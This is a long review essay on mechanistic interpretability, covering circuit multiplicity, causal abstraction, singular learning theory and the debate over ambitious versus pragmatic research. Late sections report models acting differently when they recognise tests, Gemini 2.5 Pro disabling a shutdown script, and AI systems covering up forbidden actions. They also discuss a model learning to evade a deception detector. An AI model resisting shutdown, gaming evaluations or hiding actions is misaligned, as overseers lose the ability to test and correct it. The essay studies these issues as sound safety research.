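Allowing only linear translations is a problem because some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues, that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude. A researcher who allows only linear translations could miss such a variable, but allowing any translation would let them find whatever they look for. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model when they wrote, so the linear restriction is a reasonable bet there, but it is still an assumption about how networks encode information that causal abstraction does not justify.

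Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend the definition. In their view, even a contrived translation gives control over the network in principle, but an explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances. If the algorithm above explains how a child compares pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of shapes and arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the algorithm was the wrong explanation. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located by linear translations helped predict how models would handle variants of a task.

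This seems like the right test, but it needs inputs of a different kind. Sutter and colleagues already measured their scores on held-out examples, so new sentences of the same sort may not expose a contrived translation.

The definition also has more than one version. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats many of the published versions as special cases of a more general notion, which may settle the terminology. Other versions differ in what they guarantee. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without the agreement showing where in the network each variable is, and a circuit claim must also specify that location.

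### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A fixed definition can still allow several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

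The team first ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to swaps as the algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

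As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had only one labelled circuit. Looking for the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. That gives some hope for language models, which have to fit many abilities into the same weights. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has either no valid circuit or at least that many.

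These numbers partly reflect lenient tests. The researchers counted a subnetwork as a circuit if it gave the right answers after they deleted everything else, and they didn't check what the deleted parts had been doing in the full network. A completeness test would probably eliminate many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to justify each component they leave out.

Whether the remaining rival explanations matter depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Someone who only wants to control a model could choose between explanations in the same way. An experiment could distinguish the clock and pizza algorithms, however, because they give the same answers but different scores.

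This problem is harder to put aside for a general theory. A prediction about which circuit a network will learn can be wrong only if there is a fact about which circuit it learned. If thousands of incompatible descriptions pass the test, almost any prediction will match one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also object to phrases such as "the IOI circuit", the usual name for the indirect-object circuit, because such phrases encourage researchers to overlook other equally valid circuits. It might be better for a theory to predict what all the valid circuits have in common, as the theories of modular addition do when they predict waves.

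### Why one circuit forms and not another

Theorists could specify the data exactly for induction heads and modular addition, but they can't do this for photographs or ordinary language. A theory that covers them would therefore need some other description of the data. Researchers already know that word frequencies follow a power law in many languages and that images have similar statistics at different scales. Simon and colleagues ask whether a small set of such statistics determines what a network learns, and whether the set changes during training. Word frequencies alone are unlikely to be enough, because induction heads depend on how reliably one token follows another, which counts of single words don't measure.

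The theory would also have to account for chance, such as the random starting weights that seem to determine which frequencies a network uses for modular addition. In such cases, researchers may be able to predict only which circuits could form and how often each will appear.

### From parts to a whole model

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. People should be able to use what they know of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The review divides the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

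The first step, dividing the network into parts, is already in doubt. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious parts, but both can have several unrelated functions, and the review finds that the methods for extracting better parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Cammarata's more recent work makes the case against using neurons look weaker than it did in January 2025, but it doesn't show how to divide a model into circuits, because a neuron we can interpret may belong to many of them.

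Even a complete list of correct circuits would not explain a model unless we also knew how the circuits affect each other. The indirect-object work showed that adding up the effects of separate parts can give a very wrong answer, because other heads became active when the three most important ones were removed. Testing every combination is infeasible, since a thousand circuits form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three.

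The combined effect of small errors is also hard to predict. Suppose a computation passes through ten circuits in a row, and the description of each captures 90 per cent of the signal. The combined description captures about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) if the losses multiply, but much more if the errors partly cancel. Researchers have no general rule for telling which will happen, and the shortest proofs about small transformers failed for the same reason. Olah and colleagues hoped to break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits, but researchers have not done this for a practical model in any of the seven cases.

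### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a general theory of networks is already emerging from another direction, the mathematics of training. They point to five kinds of progress:

- Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. If the neurons apply no rule such as ReLU to their sums, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and under certain conditions theorists can calculate the whole course of training.
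- Very large networks can be simpler to describe than small ones. As layers become infinitely wide, a network behaves in one of two ways, depending on how its outputs are scaled. In the "lazy" regime its internal activations hardly change during training, and in the "rich" regime they adapt to the data.
- Some overall measurements obey simple laws. Scaling laws are the best-known example. Another concerns the sharpest curvature of the loss, which in a basic form of training rises and then stays near 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is 200.
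- Theorists can separate the effects of different training settings. One result is a way to choose the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one.
- Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with quite different designs, for example, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The lazy regime matters for circuit research because a network in it has built no new internal features to study. The similarity between networks bears on universality, but Simon and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The other results would look much the same whatever circuits the networks contained. They are encouraging evidence that training follows laws, but much weaker evidence that those laws will ever specify a circuit.

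Simon and colleagues don't claim that learning mechanics will be enough on its own. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and add a third level, a psychology of models that would study their abilities, personality and goals. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, and they describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. Elsewhere they hope that learning mechanics will explain how the parts of trained networks came to be there, as evolution does for organisms. That is more ambitious than the comparison with physics implies. Biologists did not derive evolution from mechanics, and they needed a great deal of observation to arrive at it.

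The most direct help they offer is to turn four working assumptions of interpretability into mathematical statements, then find out when each one is true. The cases already contain findings that put some strain on all four:

| Assumption | Meaning | A finding that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representability | Features are directions in activation space | Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a curve in six dimensions |
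| Locality | Features and circuits belong to particular components | Other heads in GPT-2 take over when the name movers are gone |
| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs | The rotation circuit works on every sum |
| Compositionality | Complex computations consist of simpler modules | No one has split the 432-parameter network into modules that explain its accuracy |

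Each finding suggests that the assumption beside it holds under some conditions but not others, and nobody can yet state those conditions. With a theory that derived them from the data and the training process, circuit researchers could judge which of their tools to trust on a given model. They could also answer Sutter and colleagues on principled grounds, because a proof that training produces linear features would justify allowing only linear translations.

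Simon and colleagues list the definition of a feature among their ten open problems. Interpretability researchers use the word for something with a meaning, such as a curve or the state of Texas. Theorists who say that a network "learns features" may mean only that its internal activations have moved away from their random starting values, which is an exact definition but doesn't refer to meaning. Because the interpretability researchers' definition has no agreed mathematical form, Olah's claim that features are the fundamental units of networks is hard to prove or refute. Another open problem is whether training minimises some measure of complexity and, if so, whether the sparse features and circuits that people find are what that minimum looks like.

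### Singular learning theory

Another group of researchers already has a candidate for that measure. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes a trained network by how freely its weights can change without making its predictions worse. Applying the theory to circuits is called developmental interpretability, because researchers follow the measurements through training. Simon and colleagues think this programme shares their goal but uses different tools.

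The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount *ε* of the trained network's. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* to the power λ. Suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by *u* and *v* raises the loss by *u*² + *v*². The region is then a disc with an area proportional to *ε*, so λ = 1. If the rise is (*u* + *v*)² instead, increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same amount does not change the loss. The region is then a strip whose width, and therefore area, is proportional to the square root of *ε*, so λ = ½. When λ is lower, more of the nearby weight settings fit the data almost equally well, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

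The theory assumes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After *n* examples, its preference for solution 1 over solution 2 is approximately

log odds = *n* × (loss₂ − loss₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) × log *n*.

If two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian updating favors the simpler one. With 1,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 2, the odds are 1,000² to 1, or a million to one. This general principle about which circuit should form can be applied without knowing what the circuit does. But networks learn by gradient descent, and Wang and Murfet (2026) say in *Patterning* that its match with Bayesian updating has some support but remains a hypothesis.

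*Patterning* also provides the clearest link between this theory and circuits. Its method uses susceptibilities, which measure how each component of a network would respond if some kind of text became slightly more common in the training data. Collected in a matrix χ, they give

change in structure = χ × change in data.

Inverting the matrix lets a researcher choose a change in structure and calculate the change in data that should produce it.

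The team applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters. *Structural Inference* (2025) had already found that one of the main patterns in this model's matrix connects repeated sequences in the text with the heads of the induction circuit. When Wang and Murfet retrained the model, the circuit formed sooner if they gave the relevant tokens more weight, and late or not at all if they gave them less.

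Even without this mathematics, one might expect more repetition to favour induction heads. The result of a second experiment is harder to explain without it. Small transformers had to classify strings of brackets, and two algorithms fitted the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string ")(" passes only the second check. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. These were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Retraining on adjusted data changed the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. Accuracy gave no reason to expect this change, because both algorithms already classified every training example correctly.

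Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, also estimated the coefficient for individual components, tracking it for every head in a two-layer transformer. Heads of the same type followed similar curves through training, so the team could separate the induction heads from those that memorise common phrases using the curves alone. In the second layer, heads with simple algorithms had lower values. Two induction heads had almost the same value on general text but different values on computer code, and ablations confirmed that one of them was more involved with punctuation and special characters. The true coefficients of such models are unknown, and the team trusts the order of its estimates more than their size.

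Most of this evidence comes from very small models, as *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) acknowledges for susceptibilities. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a stricter test in November on Pythia-1B, which has 144 heads and MLPs. They first used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for matching brackets. Then they measured the geometry of every component at 154 points in training and checked whether that geometry changed when the component's causal effect did.

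Changes in the steepness of the loss around a component correlated moderately with changes in its effect, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, so the measurement was better for detecting when the model was changing than for identifying which component was responsible. Another measure, which counts the tightly constrained directions, was specific to each component but did not follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. The model had also only partly learned the task, with the right closing bracket as its top choice 59.5 per cent of the time.

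Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the coefficient. At this scale, the standard settings move each weight by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the original network.

One of their measurements is relevant to combining circuits. They moved the weights of two components together and subtracted the effects of moving each one alone. The remainder is the interaction between the two, and it tracked the interaction that appeared when they ablated both. If this holds for other tasks, researchers could estimate from the weights which parts of a model they can study separately and which they have to study together.

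## The dispute over whether circuits should come first

The case for finding circuits first depends on four premises: trained networks contain explanations people can read, the search for them should begin with small parts, researchers should describe finished networks before explaining how training produced them, and full understanding is worth pursuing now. Most critics attack one or two of these premises and accept others, so their objections don't form a single opposing view.

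### Do readable explanations exist?

Circuit research can succeed only if people can understand what networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The strong form holds that people can understand everything that matters to an AI system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Both would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect a model's behaviour but can't be translated into terms people understand.

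Researchers were puzzled at first by the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 but can now explain what they do in one sentence, so an unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily an alien one. Still, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that explanatory optimism is true. They call it a conjecture, leave its key terms for others to define, and say that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes the weak form.

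Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large models can be explained briefly enough for a person to hold the explanation in mind. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If a model could be explained that briefly, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler one in the first place. They also think that any short account will leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

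A large language model may still have a short explanation. Much of its size may go into storing facts, which an explanation of how the model retrieves them needn't repeat, just as a page can explain how an encyclopaedia is organised and how to find an entry without reproducing the entries. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago. But people can often understand an algorithm that they could not have written. Cammarata and colleagues, for example, built working curve detectors by hand only after studying the trained ones.

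The argument from unusual cases is harder to answer. The indirect-object circuit scored well on average but failed systematically on some ordinary sentences. Researchers were able to use the bracket-averaging circuit in OpenAI's sparse model, however, to find inputs that the model got wrong. An explanation can therefore reveal exceptions if it states the algorithm, but is much less likely to if it only lists important components.

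Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, which they describe as more than a decade of excitement with almost no returns. In one of their examples, from 2021, the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share a theme, but the theme vanished when researchers used a different collection of text. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. The components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

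Some of the other failures on the list belong to a different kind of research, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare such methods to behaviourism in psychology, because the methods explain outputs by inputs and ignore what happens in between. Research on circuits has also had practical benefits. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers. The claim of almost no returns is therefore overstated, although a few improvements to architectures fall far short of an understanding of large models.

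Interpretability tools can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and saliency maps gave sensible-looking results on networks with random weights. Some of the meaning must come from patterns in the data or from the people doing the labelling. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a readable explanation exists, and correctly predicting the effect of changing a feature is much better evidence.

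Whether an explanation exists also depends on how precise it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A developer who wants to steer a model may need only a rough account, while one who has to guarantee its safety needs a much more precise one. The evidence for explanatory optimism is reasonably good for rough accounts, but researchers have achieved the greater precision only with tiny networks.

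### Are small parts the right place to start?

David Marr, a neuroscientist, described three levels of understanding a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It adds digits from right to left and carries, using either gears or electronics. Marr thought that studying only neurons would not explain vision, just as studying only feathers would not explain flight.

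Critics can use Marr's argument against circuit research, but circuits are not at his lowest level. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, researchers already know essentially everything about how a network is implemented, but they don't know the algorithm. Davies and Khakzar add that, without some interpretation, all one can say about a trained network at Marr's middle level is that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the whole calculation from input to output.

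Marr's advice to begin with the computation works well if someone can state what the network computes, as with modular addition. Even then, knowing the computation wasn't enough to tell whether a network used the clock or the pizza algorithm. For a language model, the description of the computation may be only "predict the next token", from which we can infer almost nothing about the steps.

#### A microprocessor and a worm

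Neuroscience offers two discouraging precedents. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They had its complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor while the chip ran a game (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall).

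Removing transistors one at a time sometimes stopped one game but not the others. The transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so a researcher who concluded from this that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be badly wrong. Other standard analyses found patterns in the recordings but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording's experiment is a serious warning about ablation, which circuit researchers use constantly, but it is less damaging to the idea of starting with parts. Engineers understand the chip used in the experiment very well by grouping transistors into logic gates, gates into adders and registers, and those into a machine that executes instructions. Jonas and Kording's methods failed to find these intermediate units. Their experiment therefore supports checking a circuit by several methods, and trying each method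 first on a system whose workings are known, such as a toy network.

The second precedent is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections among its 302 neurons. Four decades later, nobody can use that map to predict everything the worm does.

However, the map shows only which neurons connect, not how strong each connection is or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also omits the chemical signals that act outside those connections. An artificial network has no such gaps, because its weights specify the sign and strength of every connection. The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough, which few circuit researchers would dispute, but it also provides an example in their favour. In 1985, Martin Chalfie and colleagues combined wiring data with experiments in which they killed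 single neurons with a laser, and worked out the circuit that makes the worm move away from a touch. Explaining small circuits was easier than explaining the whole animal, but it has not led to an explanation of the whole.

#### Explaining a network without explaining its neurons

A different approach skips the parts altogether. David Sussillo and Omri Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), studied recurrent networks, which update their activations again and again. They looked for fixed points, the states in which a network would stay if it received no new input. An invented network with one neuron shows the idea. Suppose its activation *x* changes at the rate

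−*x* + 2 tanh(*x*),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The rate is zero at three values of *x*: 0, about 1.92 and about −1.92. If *x* is slightly above 0, it keeps rising until it reaches 1.92. If it starts near 1.92, it returns there. So the neuron settles at one of the two outer values and stays there until a strong enough input pushes it past 0. It can remember one bit.

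In a network with many neurons, fixed points are harder to find. Sussillo and Barak searched for them by computer, minimising

½ × |rate of change of all the activations|²,

which is zero only at a fixed point. They then approximated the network near each point by a linear system, which is easy to analyse. One of their networks had three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a positive or negative pulse, and it had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each. The network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which attract the network from most directions and repel it along one or a few. These guided the network from one memory to the next when a pulse arrived.

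This explains how the network remembers and switches without describing any single neuron. It is probably the best counterexample to the claim that understanding must start with small parts. But the task has only eight states to remember, and the method suits networks that settle into a resting state over time. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers and has no such state. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that the two approaches can work together, since the researchers started from a graph of features and ended with a curve that describes many features at once.

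Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, another method that starts above the level of neurons. Researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with some trait, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the organisation of the parts may matter more than any one part, because models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes whole layers. Olah and others would agree that single neurons aren't enough, which is why they look for circuits. Turning a trait up or down is useful, but it doesn't show how the model computes the trait or when the method will stop working.

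The history of genetics more strongly supports starting with a general theory. Olah concedes that biologists studied heredity before anyone knew about DNA, but they also used a general theory of it to make correct numerical predictions for decades without knowing the mechanism. Gregor Mendel predicted the proportions of traits in pea plants in the 1860s, and by 1913 Alfred Sturtevant had mapped the order of several genes on a fruit fly's chromosome from breeding results alone.

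Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that low-level explanations may be hard, or even impossible, to turn into higher-level ones. They note that nobody has settled whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. If networks are similar, even a complete list of circuits might not yield the general laws. Olah's defence is that low-level knowledge explains where general laws break down. This is sound, but it justifies studying circuits alongside a general theory rather than before it.

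### Should description come before the study of training?

Biderman and colleagues accept that mechanisms matter but object to studying them mainly in finished models. They argue that most work on circuits describes what a model computes and leaves out why the model came to compute it. A science of AI, in their view, should enable researchers to do three increasingly difficult things:

- predict a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before training begins
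- notice during training that a model is developing an unwanted property, and correct it
- choose the desired properties in advance and design a training procedure that reliably produces them.

The critics' best example of what goes wrong when circuits come first is neurons in image models that respond to just one category. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that these neurons made the models perform worse, and Ranadive and colleagues showed in 2023 that they were left over from an early stage of training. The neurons had seemed a promising way to understand a network because their meaning was so clear, and a catalogue of the finished network would have listed them among its clearest features.

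The example also shows that description is useful, since researchers discovered that the neurons were harmful by experimenting on the neurons themselves, and only afterwards learned from training why they existed. In a study that Biderman and colleagues praise, Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop internal structures that track grammar. By changing when these structures appeared, they confirmed that the structures help models learn grammatical rules. This evidence is stronger than any test on a finished model could provide, but it also depended on description, because the researchers had to know which structure to look for.

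Biderman and colleagues also argue that a theory should describe whatever stays the same across training runs. If a neuron's role changes from one run to the next, a statement about that neuron only describes an accident of one run. This is a good objection to detailed maps of a single model. In modular addition networks, for example, the waves recur but their frequencies vary from run to run. Researchers can look for what stays the same without a theory of training, by comparing circuits across several models, but few do this.

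The historical examples in *Fix it in Post* don't clearly support its argument, because in both of them careful description came first. The Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables of the results before there was a full theory of flight. Biderman and colleagues present this as an advance on trial and error, with the theory following later. In their other example, Darwin examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long, then predicted that a moth with an extremely long proboscis must exist in Madagascar.

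Scaling laws are a better case for building theory first, since they predict a model's loss without any knowledge of its circuits. But loss is only one number, and Biderman and colleagues themselves say that fitting a curve to past runs is not the same as understanding.

Olah's comparison with biology allows for both describing circuits and building theories. In a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, he likens comparing networks to comparative anatomy, and following a network through training to developmental anatomy. The successful theories of induction heads and modular addition came from combining the two kinds of work. This supports describing at least one example before theorising about it, but not waiting until the catalogue of circuits is complete. Most circuit papers describe a circuit without going on to build a theory.

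### Is full understanding worth pursuing now?

Two large laboratories have moved away from this goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and finding a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress on it. They say researchers should then try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model.

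Their main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero on Anthropic's existing tests, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent, so the team had uncovered the problem without finding a circuit.

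The DeepMind team also draws on its disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. When the researchers turned to practical tests, their results mostly contradicted one of their main predictions, that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

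In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions had priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown had priority, the model always complied.

That method works only while models write down the reasoning that drives their actions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that models are doing this less dependably. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without putting its reasoning into words than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, the simplest methods may stop working, and researchers will then need to look inside the models.

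Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 nevertheless moves Anthropic's team in the same direction as DeepMind's. For years the team mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new ways of describing models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey cites the growing need to investigate real incidents, including AI systems attacking real computers and trying to cover up forbidden actions. In April 2025, Amodei still hoped that interpretability would offer something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

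#### The defence of the ambitious aim

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, replies to the pragmatic turn with what he presents as his personal opinion. He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He thinks understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which shows the program's state directly and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks knowledge of why a safety method works is more likely to carry over to future systems, and adds that someone who fixes software by switching settings at random can't tell when the fix will fail.

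Gao disputes the charge that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and measure how much worse the model gets, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but he takes this to mean there is plenty of room for progress. Because every method scores zero, researchers can't yet use the strictest measures to tell a promising method from a hopeless one, and a flawed explanation might pass the weaker tests that do give useful feedback. Gao wants to raise the standard step by step until researchers have a model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, that they can understand.

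The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on Gao's essay, who argued that nobody can hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Backup heads and negative heads, like those in the indirect-object circuit, make such structure hard to rule out in practice as well as in theory. The commenter also asked why the work should be called ambitious if it aims only to give more reliable answers than other methods, but still wanted most of this research to continue because it may produce new tools and apply to very different future systems.

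Another commenter defended the ambitious aim by pointing to a limit of pragmatic methods. Suppose developers build a detector for deception and train a model until the detector stops flagging it. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them in ways the detector misses. Someone who understood the cause of the deception could try to correct it directly, and might be harder to fool. This is the best reason to want more than useful signals, although nobody has shown that a full account of a large model would resist this kind of concealment.

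The pragmatic standard could also exclude valuable research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that work on model internals has to compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The history of circuits offers some evidence for this worry. The DeepMind team wants stronger justification for research on toy models and GPT-2 small, because those models' quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. Yet the two circuits with the best theories of how they form both came from very small transformers. A laboratory that judged those projects by their immediate use for safety might well have rejected them.

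A comment on the DeepMind post makes the same point about science in general, asking how Newton or Darwin could have planned the effects of their theories. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some researchers to continue with it, but expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on taking networks apart, though whether that is too many depends on what else they could be doing.

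#### Feasibility and urgency

People on both sides often combine the question of whether full understanding is possible with the separate question of whether it could arrive in time to be useful. Alien concepts, missed edge cases and the amount of detail in a large model are reasons to doubt that it is possible, and would be if researchers had a century. The prospect of dangerous AI arriving soon is a reason to work on something else first, even if researchers were certain to succeed in 20 years.

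The positions in this debate make sense only when the question of whether ambitious interpretability can work is kept separate from the question of whether to pursue it. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that ambitious methods would work with enough time and investment, but it recommends other work. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, but recommends pursuing it because the benefits would be so large. The essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that interpretability can ever be a dependable safeguard, but supports using it alongside others. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to rejecting the programme solely because of doubts about its feasibility, but even they would reduce it rather than end it.

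DeepMind's failed predictions about sparse autoencoders are evidence against one tool, but only weak evidence against the possibility of understanding networks by other means. Anthropic's change of priorities is even weaker evidence about feasibility, since the first reasons Lindsey gives are about urgent needs. If AI systems take over much of the labour of finding circuits, as some of Gao's supporters hope, the work could go much faster, which would weaken the objection from urgency. It would not help with alien concepts, and Biderman and colleagues warn that research only machines can follow may give people better models without better understanding.

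Neither judgement settles how to build a general theory. The laboratories are deciding how to make particular models safer in limited time, and a theory that took 20 years could succeed as science but arrive too late to help them.
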